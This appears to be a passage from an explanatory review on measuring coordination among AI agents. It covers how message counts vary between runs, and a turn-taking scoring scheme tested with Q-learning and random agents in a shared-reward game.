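Process measures can also be unreliable. Destefanis and Aste ran many set-ups in two batches with identical prompts. When agents had to piece together a specification from scattered parts, the number of messages differed significantly between batches in 13 of 27 set-ups. One set-up averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other. When the work was a fixed chain of steps, message counts did not differ significantly in any set-up. A single run is therefore a poor guide to how a team usually communicates, especially if the task lets the agents organise themselves freely.

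### Taking turns

The order in which agents receive rewards can matter as much as the total, because it determines how long each user has to wait. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) study a game in which two to ten agents race for a jar of honey. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If some but not all arrive together, each gets a smaller fixed reward, and if all arrive together, none of them gets anything. The highest total is 100 per round, which agents can earn by taking turns or by letting the same agent win every time.

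Their main measure of turn-taking looks at every stretch of n consecutive rounds, where n is the number of agents. If every round has a single winner, the score for the stretch is

(number of different winners / n)²

and ties reduce it. The overall score is the average over all stretches. These are the results for two agents, A and B:

| Winners over eight rounds | Share of the optimum | Wins for A and B | Turn-taking |
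|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 100% | 4 and 4 | 1.00 |
| A A A A B B B B | 100% | 4 and 4 | 0.36 |
| A A A A A A A A | 100% | 8 and 0 | 0.25 |

All three patterns have a coordination gap of zero. Comparing the agents' rewards would reveal the third, but only a measure that accounts for timing can distinguish the first two. As a baseline, two agents that move at random earn 82% of the optimum and score 0.49 for turn-taking, even though they don't coordinate.

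The researchers trained agents with Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, and compared them with agents that moved at random. The next table uses results from a follow-up paper, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026). Evenness is the agents' average reward divided by the highest reward any agent received. Each cell gives the trained agents' score, then the random agents' score.

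| Agents | Share of the optimum | Evenness | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.97 | 0.32 / 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.52 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.13 / 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.46 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.06 / 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.03 / 0.15 |

Both papers argue that the usual measures hide a failure to coordinate, which is true of evenness but not of total reward. Evenness is nearly perfect for eight trained agents even though they take turns much less than random agents do. But the trained agents earned less than random play in every row, so anyone who compared the two coordination gaps would have noticed the problem. Turn-taking scores add information about who has to wait. Because the learning method is simple, the results are more informative about how to measure coordination than about what current agents can do.

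Strict alternation isn't always the right target. Some users have more urgent needs, and the follow-up includes a version of its measure for agents entitled to unequal shares. Switching can also take time. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that share a single-lane bridge. Letting several cars cross in one direction before switching may move more traffic than alternating car by car, and the longest wait would then be a better measure than the regularity of turns.
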